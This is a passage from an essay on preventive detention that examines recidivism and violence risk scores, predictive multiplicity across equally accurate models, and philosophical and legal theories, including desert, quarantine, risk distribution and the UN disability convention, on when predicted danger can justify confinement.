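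The two decisions also require different findings, since a court must find that the spectator did not pay, while a parole board must judge how likely an offence is. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a study of prisons in Catalonia, cites a 1979 Spanish law that requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour as release approaches. When the legal question is about probability, a well-calibrated score is relevant evidence. In its 2016 *Loomis* ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly allowed scores based on group data in sentencing but required warnings about them. A board would go wrong only if it treated a 40% probability as a finding that this man will reoffend.

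### Treating someone as an individual

The moral complaint remains even if a score is good evidence. The best-known reply comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nobody can make decisions about people without generalising. An airline that retires all pilots at a fixed age knows that some older pilots fly well. It could test each pilot instead, but it would then be relying on the generalisation that people who fail the test tend to fly badly. Individual assessment therefore replaces a coarse generalisation with a finer one. On this view, a statistically sound generalisation isn't unfair merely because it is wrong about some people, though Schauer accepts that there can be other reasons to forbid one, as with generalisations based on race.

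Clinical judgement also involves generalising from other people. A psychiatrist who worries because a patient has stopped his medication and begun talking angrily about a neighbour is drawing on experience with earlier patients. Usually nobody has counted those patients or recorded what happened to them. Researchers can compare a formula's predictions with outcomes, but they can rarely do this for a psychiatrist's hunches.

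The psychiatrist's one advantage is the ability to notice a fact that no formula includes. Singh and Castillo cite a 2025 study by Portela and colleagues as evidence that predictions of reoffending are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method and can overrule the model. But they also cite it for the finding that experts and laypeople both tend to overestimate the risk.

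The philosopher and legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson agrees that using statistics about people is not disrespectful in itself. In Eidelson's account, respecting someone's individuality requires a decision-maker to give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how the person has used their autonomy to shape their life. The decision-maker must also not judge the person's likely choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose for themselves.

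A parole board can meet both requirements while using a man's criminal record, because the record is largely a history of his choices, unlike his sex or the neighbourhood he grew up in. The board would fail the first requirement if it read his record but ignored good evidence that he had left a gang. Singh and Castillo mention press reports of a similar case in Catalonia, where prison assessment teams had lowered prisoners' high scores and given reasons, but prosecutors opposing parole cited the original scores. By Eidelson's standard, the prosecutors were wrong even if the original scores were well calibrated.

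Schauer and Eidelson would often recommend the same thing, because evidence about a person's choices usually improves the prediction. They seem to disagree when that evidence takes a lot of work to gather and would change few decisions. Schauer's reasoning would let an institution skip that work, whereas Eidelson's gives the person a claim to be looked at more closely. When the decision could mean another year in prison, Eidelson has the better case, since a few hours of a board's time is a small burden by comparison. This supports a duty to consider more than the score, but not a ban on scores.

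Eidelson's account fits psychiatric wards less well. PRIME uses many facts that patients did not choose, such as diagnosis and race. Even a threat made during acute psychosis may reveal little about how the patient uses their autonomy. To respect a patient's individuality in Eidelson's sense, a hospital would have to look beyond the past week to how the patient lives when well.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

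Someone who accepts group statistics still has to decide which group to use. A prisoner might belong to the group of men with five convictions, the group first convicted after 30, and countless others, each with its own rate of reoffending. Different models in effect put him in different groups. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) call conflicting predictions from competing models *predictive multiplicity*. They found that real datasets, including ones on reoffending, can allow "wildly conflicting predictions".

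In an invented example, 28 of 100 prisoners would commit a violent offence within two years of release. Model A flags anyone with three or more convictions, and Model B flags anyone first convicted before age 18.

| Prisoners | Number | Would be violent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more convictions, first before 18 | 20 | 14 | Flag | Flag |
| Three or more convictions, first at 18 or later | 10 | 4 | Flag | No flag |
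| Fewer convictions, first before 18 | 10 | 4 | No flag | Flag |
| Fewer convictions, first at 18 or later | 60 | 6 | No flag | No flag |

Of the 100 people, each model flags 30, of whom 18 would be violent, and misses another 10 who would be. Each model classifies 78 people correctly, but they classify 20 people differently, including the man with five convictions. He is rated high risk only if the prison service happens to have bought Model A. He could reasonably ask why that purchase should affect his release, and Model A's accuracy doesn't justify it, because the other model is equally accurate.

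In a study posted in June 2026, Singh and Castillo propose that when several models are equally good, each person should get the lowest score any of them produces. In *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (2026), a TU Wien press release, Singh says it would be hard to justify giving someone a higher score just because chance had picked one of those models. The proposal extends the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in favour of the accused. The researchers also see it as a built-in appeal for prisoners, who usually cannot see the scoring rule or find out that another model would have given them a lower score.

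Researchers tested the idea on RisCanvi, a logistic regression tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 and that combines 20 static and 23 dynamic factors. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and built new models that add up whole-number points and never raise a person's score for making progress in prison. They kept 78 models with nearly the same accuracy on the training data and similar differences in error rates between groups. The test covered 1,881 people released in 2019, about 29% of whom returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

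All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. That is much better than it could have been. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on average agreement, which for a large set of models is roughly

minimum agreement = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

where e is the models' average error rate. With an error rate of 35%, agreement could be as low as about 54%, because the models could make their mistakes about different people. In Catalonia they mostly made the same mistakes, even though their weights differed considerably. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the cut-off.

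### What the lower-risk rule costs

In the invented example, the rule removes the flag from the 20 people about whom the models disagree. The number of harmless people flagged falls from 12 to 6, but the number of violent people missed rises from 10 to 14.

The Catalan results show a similar trade:

| | False positive rate | Share of returners missed |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as tested | 5.2% | 84.3% |
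| A single new points model, averaged over ten runs | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lower-risk rule across 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single new model, the rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people in the test, but it would miss about 77 more who went back to prison. The study doesn't show how many of those 77 committed violent offences, because it counted returns to prison for any crime. A parole board would need that number before adopting the rule to predict violence.

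Singh and Castillo accept that the rule reduces public safety, but note that it misses far fewer people than RisCanvi does. It does, but RisCanvi also flags very few people. Replacing it with the new models and the lower-risk rule would produce about five times as many wrong flags, so prisoners in Catalonia might reasonably prefer the existing tool.

The rule also has much the same effect as raising the cut-off. In the invented example, a single model that used both facts would give the four groups risks of 70%, 40%, 40% and 10%. With a cut-off of 50%, it would flag the same 20 people as the rule. In Catalonia, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 70.6% under the rule and 70.0% for a single new model, so the rule mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. The researchers compared the rule with averaging the models, choosing one at random and taking the highest score. Those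 comparisons do not show whether one model with a higher cut-off would have done just as well.

The training data may also have made the rule look more effective than it is. About 55% of the people in the data had returned to prison, nearly twice the rate in the test, because the researchers left out people released from 2015 to 2018 who had not yet returned. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, so lowering their scores is likely to help. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the gap but say that any tool trained on recent releases will have it.

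Adding a model to the set can lower a person's score but never raise it, so whoever chooses the models has some control over how many people are flagged. A prison service using the rule should fix the set in advance and publish how it chose the models. Otherwise the rule will only replace an arbitrary choice of one model with an arbitrary choice of 78.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) try to reduce the disagreement between models in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. They find places where two models conflict, correct the predictions that look biased, and can then combine the results into a single interpretable model. This should help when one of the models is wrong about a kind of person, but less in borderline cases like the man with five convictions, where a 40% risk may be the best estimate anyone can make. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual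 performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that failing to report such arbitrariness conflicts with the European Union's AI Act. At the least, a parole board should know when a prisoner's label depends on the choice of model.

Singh and Castillo defend their rule for punitive uses, in which an inflated score harms the person flagged. On a psychiatric ward, a flag may lead to seclusion, but it may also lead to a helpful talk with a nurse, so a patient who loses the flag under the rule could avoid seclusion but also miss the talk. A hospital could apply the rule only to coercive measures. Nurses would then offer a talk to any patient flagged by at least one model, but a flag would count towards seclusion only if all the models agreed.

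## Whether predicted danger can justify taking someone's liberty

Better models and higher cut-offs can reduce the number of harmless people whom a hospital or parole board confines, but reducing these errors does not establish that it is right to confine people who are dangerous.

### A prediction that cannot be wrong

Suppose a model that never makes mistakes predicts that a man with no convictions and no mental disorder will kill a stranger next year. Nobody could object to detaining him on the grounds that he might be a false positive or that another model would have given him a lower score. If detaining him would still be wrong, the problem is with preventive detention itself, and more accurate predictions would not solve it.

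The example makes sense only if the prediction is about what he will do without intervention. If he were going to kill whatever anyone did, detention could not save the victim. A predictor this good could presumably also show what he would do if the police warned him or a clinic treated his drinking. The state would need to detain him only if every milder measure would fail. An OASys or PRIME score is much less informative, because it gives a single probability and does not compare the measures staff could take.

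People disagree about whether to detain a man even when he is certain to kill. The legal scholar Michael Corrado (1996) tried to make sense of two conflicting ideas about *pure preventive detention*, which here means confining a person who is responsible for his actions only because he is dangerous. One idea is that it is sometimes the only solution to a grave social problem, and the other is that it is never acceptable. Someone who would detain a man who is certain to kill may still refuse to detain a man with a 40% risk, so accepting preventive detention in principle does not settle what to do with real risk scores.

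### Desert and respect for choice

The American legal scholar Stephen Morse would leave the man free. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, Morse defends only two grounds for detention, desert and disease. Either the person has committed a crime and deserves punishment, or a disorder has made the person not responsible for the danger. The man in the example meets neither condition. The argument for leaving him free runs roughly as follows:

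1. A responsible person can choose not to commit a crime.
2. Respecting such a person means leaving that choice open until he makes it.
3. Detaining him because of a prediction takes the choice away.
4. So the state may not detain him until he has acted.

Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, similarly holds that the state may coerce responsible people only once they have embarked on a crime. The police need not wait for the killing. If the man takes a knife and follows his victim home, they may be able to arrest him for attempted murder or for carrying the weapon.

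Morse accepts that limiting detention in this way makes the public less safe. In the example, it means that the victim will certainly die. She could ask why the killer's chance to change his mind matters more than her life, when the predictor has shown that he will not change it. A defender of Morse can reply that the man is not yet guilty of anything, and that nobody's liberty would be secure if it depended on what officials expected them to do. That is a good reason to deny real governments this power, but it is a weaker answer to this victim, because the officials in her case make no mistakes.

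The second premise is also open to challenge. Douglas (2019), in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, looks for a principle of respect that would rule out all preventive detention without also ruling out harmless practices. Highway barriers stop drivers as they would stop dangerous animals, yet they do not seem disrespectful. A tax authority that watches the very rich more closely because they evade more tax is predicting that they will behave badly, but this does not seem disrespectful either. Authorities can also combine detention with talking therapy, which treats the person as someone who can respond to reasons.

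Douglas concludes that preventive detention is not always disrespectful. It can be if officials exaggerate a person's moral failings or base the prediction on things the person is not responsible for, such as age and sex. Past conduct and declared plans are fairer grounds. OASys uses both kinds of grounds, since it includes a prisoner's sex and age as well as past convictions.

Detention can take years of someone's life, whereas barriers and tax inspections burden people very little. Douglas doubts that the size of the burden affects whether a judgement about someone is disrespectful, and he seems right. But a heavy burden needs a strong justification even when it involves no disrespect. The more serious complaint about detention may be that the person detained does not deserve it.

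*Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders* (Morse, 2004) concludes that pure preventive detention is more common than people usually think, that it violates basic American assumptions about liberty, and that it will continue anyway. Morse does not claim that American practice follows the two-ground rule.

### The comparison with quarantine

Health authorities sometimes confine people who carry a dangerous infection through no fault of their own. If it were always wrong to confine people who don't deserve it, quarantine would be wrong too. Schoeman's *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1981) set out conditions under which civil preventive detention might be legitimate, and the philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso have since based a theory of criminal justice on the comparison with quarantine.

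Pereboom and Caruso doubt that anyone has free will of the kind that would make punishment deserved. Shaw, in *Justice without Moral Responsibility*, explains the reasoning behind such doubts. If genes and upbringing determine what people do, then their actions are the inevitable result of causes for which they were not responsible. If nothing determines what they do, their actions are a matter of luck. The quarantine argument then has four steps:

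1. Nobody deserves, in the most basic sense, to suffer for what they have done.
2. The state may still confine a blameless carrier of a serious disease when this is necessary to protect others.
3. A dangerous offender also threatens others and, in that same basic sense, is also blameless.
4. So the state may confine the offender, under the same restrictions.

Quarantine should be as mild as safety allows, and the authorities should treat the disease. Likewise, a prisoner confined because of predicted danger would have a claim to decent conditions and to help in becoming safe enough to release.

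The four steps do not require a past crime, so they would seem to permit detaining the man in the perfect-predictor case. They do not permit detaining everyone with a high score, because most flags can be wrong, as about 98% were in the earlier ward example. Douglas points out that some quarantines also confine people who are unlikely to have the infection. But one missed carrier can start an epidemic, whereas a missed assailant usually harms one person or a few.

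The comparison with quarantine can also be useful to people who believe in free will, since Douglas does not rely on scepticism about it. Douglas argues that if desert limits what criminal courts may do, it also limits what health authorities may do. The main reason for the limit is to stop the state from punishing innocent people or punishing small wrongs harshly, and that reason applies whether or not the institution's purpose is to give people what they deserve. Critics who object to preventive detention because it is undeserved must therefore either drop that objection or object to quarantine as well.

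Smilansky (2011), in *Hard Determinism and Punishment*, argues that no society could live by the sceptics' theory. If offenders do not deserve confinement, as the sceptics hold, justice requires the state to compensate them generously for it. Prisons would have to be so pleasant that Smilansky calls the result "funishment". But pleasant prisons would deter fewer people from crime, so there would be more victims and more offenders to confine and compensate.

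Sceptics can reply that if nobody deserves anything, nobody deserves compensation. Smilansky answers that people deserve some things, such as clean air, simply because they are people. Someone whose air is polluted therefore deserves compensation unless he did something to deserve the pollution. Sceptics could more plausibly argue that the state owes detained people decent conditions but not luxury, and that losing one's liberty is a deterrent even in a comfortable building.

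Smilansky's problem hardly arises for psychiatric patients who have committed no crime. A hospital can make their stay as pleasant as its budget allows without encouraging anyone to become psychotic. The same is true of the man in the perfect-predictor case, whom the state could house well and pay. Compensation would make the public bear some of the burden of its own protection, though it would not give him back his year.

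### Sharing the risk between victims and prisoners

Jean Floud and Warren Young treated the problem as one of distributing risk fairly in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice*, a 1981 report for the Howard League, a British penal reform charity. A parole board cannot eliminate the risk, but it can decide who bears it. If the board releases a man with a 40% risk of violent reoffending, other people bear the risk that he will attack them. If it refuses, he bears the risk of being detained when he would not have attacked anyone.

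Floud and Young presume that a person is harmless unless that person has deliberately done grave harm. They argue that when someone must bear the risk of a mistake, it is fairer to place that risk on such an offender than on potential victims who have done nothing wrong.

However, prisoners and potential victims face different kinds of loss. If a board refuses parole for two years to 100 men who each have a 40% risk, all 100 lose two years, including about 60 who would not have offended violently. The people who would have been attacked are spared something that may be much worse, but before the event each member of the public faces only a tiny risk. The criminologist Anthony Bottoms and the legal scholar Roger Brownsword argued in 1982 that a prisoner has a right not to serve more than a proportionate sentence. They held that only a "vivid danger" can override this right, judged by how serious,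 how near and how certain the harm is. Floud and Young's defenders can rightly answer that potential victims have rights too, but this does not show that any increase in safety, however small, outweighs a prisoner's liberty.

The theory is also unclear about whether the man in the perfect-predictor case keeps the presumption. He has done no harm, so he should. But if the presumption is only a sensible guess about people whose intentions are unknown, a perfect prediction would refute it.

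### What a conviction changes

Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, avoids that difficulty by treating the presumption that a person will obey the law as a legal and moral status. He argues that people are entitled to this presumption from the state but can forfeit it by committing a crime, just as they can forfeit their liberty. A man with no convictions therefore keeps the status whatever the predictor's output, while a man convicted of a sufficiently serious crime can lose it as part of his punishment. On this view, the state may then detain the convicted man because he is dangerous, even after his prison term has ended.

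Walen considers losing the presumption that one will obey the law to be part of the sentence for a crime. On this view, a prisoner can't object to the loss just because he has served his time, but the loss has to be proportionate to the crime. A shoplifter, for example, could not lose the presumption for life.

It is hard to see how a court could judge that proportion in advance. Suppose two men commit the same serious assault and both lose the status for twenty years. One has a low risk score and never returns to custody. The other has a high score, perhaps because he was first convicted at fourteen, and spends most of the twenty years locked up. The second man has lost far more of his life, though formally the loss is the same. Walen's theory is better at explaining why a conviction matters than how long the resulting detention may last.

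Paul Robinson, an American criminal law scholar, would remove dangerousness from sentencing altogether. His *Incapacitation of the Dangerous* argues that the present system disguises preventive detention as criminal justice, which is unfair to defendants. Because the injustice is regular and intentional, he argues, it also damages the system's moral credibility and makes it worse at controlling crime. Robinson considers the advantages of separating punishment from preventive detention. Courts would then punish people for what they had done, and any detention for public safety would happen openly under different rules.

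Christopher Slobogin, another American legal scholar, also wants the preventive purpose stated openly but would keep prevention within sentencing. He defends indeterminate sentences, which have no fixed release date, with prevention as their main goal.

A separate system of detention can still be punishment in disguise. Some American states commit people they label sexual predators to secure institutions, often after they have finished their prison sentences. The Supreme Court has accepted this as civil commitment, but Morse considers it punishment. Robinson's supporters could respond that such laws fail because they are not open enough, and that a separate system makes it easier to insist on non-punitive conditions and regular review. The separation is worthwhile only if the conditions differ in practice from those of a prison.

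The theories lead to different results for the people in question:

| Theory | Man with no convictions who will certainly kill | Prisoner who has served all he deserves but is still dangerous | Dangerous psychiatric patient with no convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert and respect for choice | Leave him free | Release him | Detain only if the disorder removes responsibility |
| Quarantine | Detain if nothing milder would work | Detain on the same terms | Detain on the same terms |
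| Fair distribution of risk | Probably leave him free | Detain if his earlier crime did grave harm | Needs some other justification |
| Lost status | Leave him free | Detain if the loss of status fits the crime | Needs some other justification |
| Open preventive detention | Not ruled out | Detain, but not as punishment | Detain, but not as punishment |

Theories that rely on a past crime can justify detaining some prisoners but provide little support for detaining patients. The quarantine argument applies to both groups, but only because it takes no account of whether a person has committed a crime.

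### Desert as a cap on the sentence

People who reject pure preventive detention can still allow risk to affect how long a prisoner serves. The usual theory is *limiting retributivism*, associated with the criminologist Norval Morris. Under this theory, what an offender deserves is too imprecise to fix an exact sentence but does set an upper limit, and risk and other considerations may affect the sentence only below that limit.

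Suppose the crime of wounding deserves six to nine years in prison. A parole board may release a low-risk prisoner after six years and keep a high-risk prisoner for all nine, because neither serves more than he deserves. It may not keep anyone longer than nine years, however high his risk score.

Whether a refusal of parole stays within the cap depends on the purpose of the later years of the sentence. Douglas gives the example of a ten-year sentence with a minimum of five. If punishment and general deterrence can justify at most five years, every day after that is preventive detention, even though the court's order covers it. If the crime deserves ten years, a refusal after five stays within the cap. The written sentence is the same in both cases, so judges should state which part is for punishment.

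For most life sentences, judges in England and Wales set a minimum term for punishment, after which the prisoner stays in prison only if this is necessary to protect the public. Imprisonment for public protection, which courts used from 2005 to 2012, worked the same way. Some people given this sentence with minimum terms of less than two years were still in prison more than ten years later. Limiting retributivism cannot justify holding them that long. Anyone defending the refusals to release them would need an argument like Walen's or the quarantine theory, which also requires better conditions for the people detained.

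Even a prisoner held for less time than the cap allows can complain that an equally guilty man went home three years earlier. The usual answer is that early release is leniency, which nobody has a right to. That answer is weaker where boards release most people at the first opportunity, because staying in prison is then an extra burden in practice. It is weaker still if the decision rests on static factors, because the prisoner could have done nothing to earn the same treatment.

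Longer sentences based on risk must meet the same test. If a robbery deserves four to six years, a judge could give a low-risk robber four and a high-risk robber six, but an eight-year sentence to protect the public would exceed the six-year limit. Courts in England and Wales may set aside the presumption in favour of suspended sentences when a particular individual is at significant risk. This exception fits the theory as long as immediate imprisonment would have been proportionate regardless of the risk.

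Previous convictions make the test harder to apply because they raise the risk score and many courts also treat them as making a new crime more blameworthy. A judge who increases the sentence once for the defendant's record and again for the risk score may count the same convictions twice and exceed the cap without noticing.

The cap protects prisoners only if it reflects what their crimes deserve. A legislature could raise the normal sentence for wounding to twenty years to give parole boards more time to wait for risk to fall. Boards would then keep people longer than they deserve while staying below the legal maximum.

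### Whether mental disorder permits earlier intervention

A psychiatric patient with no convictions has no criminal sentence to limit how long they can be detained. Detaining such a patient has traditionally been justified on the grounds that impaired responsibility allows the state to act sooner. *The Preventive State*, a Law & Liberty review of a book by Corrado, describes two principles that Corrado traces through American criminal justice. The first is that the state may control crime by responsible people only through punishment and the threat of it, and the second is that preventive detention is for people who are not responsible.

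The state has reason to wait before detaining a responsible person, because that person may decide not to attack anyone. But a man with acute psychosis who believes that his neighbour is poisoning him may be unable to weigh the reasons against attacking her, and the threat of prison may not deter him. If so, the state has no responsible choice to wait for, and intervening early does not show him the disrespect that worries Morse and Duff.

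This argument is sound for the people it covers, but mental health laws cover more people, because a diagnosis does not by itself remove responsibility. In Szmukler and Kelly's *We should replace conventional mental health law with capacity-based law* (2016), the psychiatrist George Szmukler cites research showing that about half of people admitted to acute psychiatric wards retain *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand the relevant information, see how it applies to them and reason with it.

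Capacity to decide about treatment differs from responsibility for violence. A patient may understand the side effects of a drug but feel unable to disobey a voice telling him to hit someone. Another may deny being ill but know that hitting a nurse is wrong. The research shows that a hospital cannot assume a patient is unable to make responsible choices just because he has been admitted. It needs evidence that the disorder both causes the danger and impairs his control over it.

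Risk scores do not show whether a patient can be held responsible for violence. The DASA adds a point for irritability whether the cause is psychosis or anger at being locked in. PRIME estimates whether staff will log an incident, and its estimate would be the same whether or not the patient could be held responsible. A clinician therefore has to judge responsibility separately, even if the prediction is perfect.

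### Equal risk and unequal treatment

Szmukler argues that detaining people because of "disorder + risk" is discrimination. Most people who pose a serious risk to others have no mental disorder. The law allows the state to detain the minority who do before they have committed any offence, but not equally dangerous people without a disorder.

Suppose 10,000 adults in a city each have a 20% chance of committing a serious assault this year, and 500 of them have a mental disorder. A law that detained only those 500 could stop at most about 100 of the 2,000 expected assailants. It would also confine about 400 people who would not have committed a serious assault, while 9,500 people with the same risk stayed free.

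Szmukler concludes that the law should permit preventive detention on grounds of risk either for everyone or for no one. Many people would find a law covering everyone unacceptable, which suggests that they tolerate the present law partly because they do not expect it to apply to them.

Brendan Kelly, the psychiatrist who opposes Szmukler in the debate, replies that people with infectious tuberculosis can also lose their liberty while retaining full mental capacity, so disorder and risk justify detention outside psychiatry too. The comparison only partly answers Szmukler's charge, because tuberculosis laws can apply to every carrier who poses a given risk of infection, whereas mental health laws apply to only some of the people who pose a given risk of violence.

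Kelly's argument from *treatability* is better. Most mental disorders respond to treatment, so a hospital can often reduce the danger and benefit the patient at the same time, which confinement alone would not do. The Richardson Committee, which advised the British government on mental health law in 1999, took a similar view after consulting hundreds of organisations and individuals, including patients. It supported overriding a competent patient's refusal of treatment if the risk was great enough and connected with a mental disorder, and treatment was likely to help the patient.

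Szmukler cites very long stays in secure hospitals as evidence that treatment often fails to solve the problem, and thinks that programmes for anger or heavy drinking among dangerous people without a mental disorder would probably prevent more violence. If treatability justifies detention, lawmakers should explain why only people with a mental disorder are forced into treatment. They should also stop using treatability to justify detention once treatment has failed.

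Szmukler's alternative is a single law for all medical conditions. Doctors could treat someone against their will only if the person lacked decision-making capacity, whatever the cause, and treatment was in the person's best interests. Northern Ireland has passed a law of this kind. Under Szmukler's scheme, the criminal law would generally deal with a competent patient who threatened others, as it would with anyone else.

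Kelly objects that doctors would have to wait while patients became ill enough to lose capacity, and that more of them would end up in prison. Capacity can also change within an hour. Kelly adds that Szmukler and a co-author have themselves accepted exceptions for certain patients to protect others. These are serious practical problems, but they do not make diagnosis a good reason to treat equally dangerous people differently. Impaired responsibility is a better reason. A law based on it would exclude many people with a psychiatric diagnosis and include some without one, such as a man made violent by delirium after an operation.

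### Article 14 of the UN disability convention

The charge of discrimination also has a basis in international law. Under Article 14 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a disability "shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty". The convention's definition of disability includes long-term mental impairments, so it covers many psychiatric patients.

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, treats the article's ban as absolute. Under its *Guidelines on article 14* (2015), detaining someone because of an impairment together with a perceived danger to themselves or others is discriminatory and arbitrary. The Committee thus rejects a narrower reading that governments could adopt, under which a hospital that detains a dangerous patient with schizophrenia might say that the danger justifies the detention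 and that schizophrenia alone would not.

The committee relies partly on the article's drafting history. Negotiators discussed forbidding detention based "solely" or "exclusively" on disability. Opponents warned that either word would let governments combine disability with another ground, such as danger, and the final text contains neither. This is good evidence against the narrow reading, but it is not conclusive, because a state could have voted for the text without believing that it abolished civil commitment.

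The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argues that people with disabilities have the same duty as everyone else not to harm others, and that criminal and other general laws can deal with those who break it. It also opposes declaring defendants unfit to stand trial or not criminally responsible because of a disability, and wants them to have support to take part in an ordinary trial. The committee (2022) repeated that placing disabled people in institutions is detention based on impairment.

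The committee's position is hardest to accept when someone acts on a delusion. If a man attacks his neighbour because he believes she is poisoning him, convicting him as if he had made an ordinary choice treats him equally only in a formal sense, and could send him to prison, which may be worse for him than hospital. The committee could answer that hospitals have held people for longer, and with fewer safeguards, than a criminal court would have allowed. That is a strong reason to improve those safeguards, but a weaker reason to ignore his delusion.

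Szmukler's proposal does not satisfy the committee either, because the committee rejects using tests of mental capacity to justify letting someone else decide. Szmukler argues that a capacity-based law can be reconciled with the convention's emphasis on a person's will and preferences. Kelly thinks such a law would breach the convention even more clearly than existing mental health laws do.

Several states have formally declared a different understanding of the convention. Australia interprets it as allowing compulsory treatment for mental disability when it is necessary, as a last resort and with safeguards (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, *Verdrag inzake de rechten van personen met een handicap*). Ireland made a similar declaration when it ratified, according to a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2023). The committee has maintained its position and recommended that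 Norway repeal all laws allowing detention based on real or perceived impairment (Norwegian Human Rights Institution, *Involuntary deprivation of liberty and use of coercive methods*).

UN bodies also disagree with each other. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors a separate treaty on civil and political rights, accepts that states may detain someone with a disability when detention is necessary and proportionate to prevent serious harm. A memorandum from the University of Sussex describes a clear divergence between the two committees.

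In Europe the dispute now concerns a draft protocol to the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. The draft would create binding rules on involuntary psychiatric placement and treatment, including seclusion and restraint (Heuwing, *A Vote Against Making Things Worse*, 2026). Supporters see it as a way to protect patients, while opponents fear that regulating coercion will make it seem legitimate. On 28 January 2026 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly adopted a negative opinion on the draft by 63 votes to 0, with three abstentions. It cited possible conflict with the UN convention and suggested replacing the protocol with a more flexible recommendation (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, 2026).

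After the Assembly's opinion, the Council adopted a separate recommendation on respect for autonomy in mental healthcare. But the protocol was still under consideration in July 2026, when thirteen organisations used Mental Health Europe's *Joint Statement* (2026) to urge the Council again to reject it.

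## How likely and how serious the violence must be

Most legal systems allow hospitals to detain people, and parole boards to keep them in prison, because of what they might do. Lawmakers and courts therefore have to decide how much danger is enough. They usually define the threshold with words such as "likely" and "serious", so it is unclear what a risk score would have to show to meet it.

### The parts of dangerousness

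A judge who calls a man dangerous has not specified what the man might do, how likely he is to do it, or when. According to Jellema's *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2025), Christopher Slobogin defines risk as the probability that a particular type of offence will occur within a specific period if nobody intervenes.

Virginia's commitment law specifies how likely, how serious and how soon the harm must be. Until 2008, a judge could commit a mentally ill person who presented an "imminent danger" to himself or others. The judge must now find a "substantial likelihood" that, because of mental illness, the person will cause serious physical harm in the near future. A separate ground covers people who cannot protect or provide for themselves. *Understanding and Applying Virginia's New Statutory Civil Commitment Criteria* (Cohen, Bonnie and Monahan, 2008) explains that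 "danger" was too vague about how likely and how serious the harm had to be.

The harm must be serious and physical, so shouting at a nurse would not count, although the Toronto researchers counted it as violence. Cohen and colleagues take "near future" to mean about a week, because experts generally concede that they cannot predict violence from acute illness much further ahead. A predicted risk of 10% over two years, if spread evenly, is therefore only about 0.1% in any one week.

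The prediction must also rest partly on recent behaviour that caused, attempted or threatened harm. Cohen and colleagues imagine a woman with paranoid schizophrenia who believes her neighbours are foreign agents and buys a hunting knife and a rifle to defend herself. They think her purchases and statements meet this requirement, even though she has not threatened anyone in particular. A judge would still have to decide whether serious harm was likely enough.

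Finally, the judge must find that less restrictive treatment would be inappropriate. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of seriously injuring someone if he goes home alone, but a 12% risk if nurses visit daily to supervise his medication. The hospital can use only the 12% risk to justify detaining him, because the visits would remove the rest.

Virginia's law gives no percentage for "substantial likelihood". Cohen and colleagues offer the opinion that the phrase does not mean "more likely than not" and that a one-in-four risk is enough, particularly if the harm could be fatal. Other American laws are no more exact. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, a study of risk perception in mental health law, lists standards that use "dangerous", "likelihood" and "substantial risk". Stephen Morse complained in 1982 that judges each supply their own meaning for such words, which makes the system "essentially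 lawless".

### Deriving a threshold

According to Cohen and colleagues, clinicians and judges tend to use a sliding scale, requiring a lower probability when the possible harm is more serious. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can make the scale exact.

Let p be the probability that a person will be violent if released. Let L be the cost of detaining someone needlessly and H the cost of violence that detention would have prevented. Detaining the person risks a needless detention, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Releasing the person risks violence, with an expected cost of p × H. Detention has the lower expected cost when

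p × H > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + H)

The threshold is 20% if the violence is four times as bad as the needless detention, and about 91% if the needless detention is ten times as bad as the violence.

Jellema traces this formula to a 1967 article by Kaplan about criminal trials and applies it to two extreme cases of preventive detention. In the first, the state confines people for three days to prevent a killing. If the killing is ten times as bad as a needless confinement, the threshold is 9%. In the second, the state confines people for two years to prevent assaults that leave victims mostly unhurt. If a needless confinement is ten times as bad as such an assault, the threshold is 91%.

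The second result shows a flaw in the formula. If two years' confinement is ten times as bad as the assault it prevents, confining someone makes little sense even when the assault is certain. The formula misses this because it gives no cost to detaining a person who really would have been violent. Jellema cites Stevenson and Mayson's argument that a criminal court may ignore the harm that punishment does to a guilty person, who in theory deserves it, but that nobody deserves preventive detention. If D is the cost of detaining someone who would have been violent, the threshold becomes

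p > L / (L + H − D)

If detention is equally bad for everyone, D equals L and the threshold is L / H. When H is four times L, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%. When L is ten times H, no probability is high enough to justify detention. A prisoner still serving the time he deserves has a weaker claim to have the harm of detention counted in full, which is one reason for a parole law to accept a lower threshold than a commitment law.

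The formula cannot supply the values of L, H and D. Jellema tries some for an imaginary two-year detention of repeat violent offenders. Treating a needless detention as a tenth as bad as a missed attack gives a threshold of about 10%, which Jellema rejects as far too low. Treating it as 70% as bad gives about 52%, which Jellema accepts. Philosophers call this method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together *reflective equilibrium*. It makes the assumptions easy to criticise, but it does not independently support the 52% threshold, because Jellema changed the values in response to a first answer that looked wrong.

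### Rights and costs

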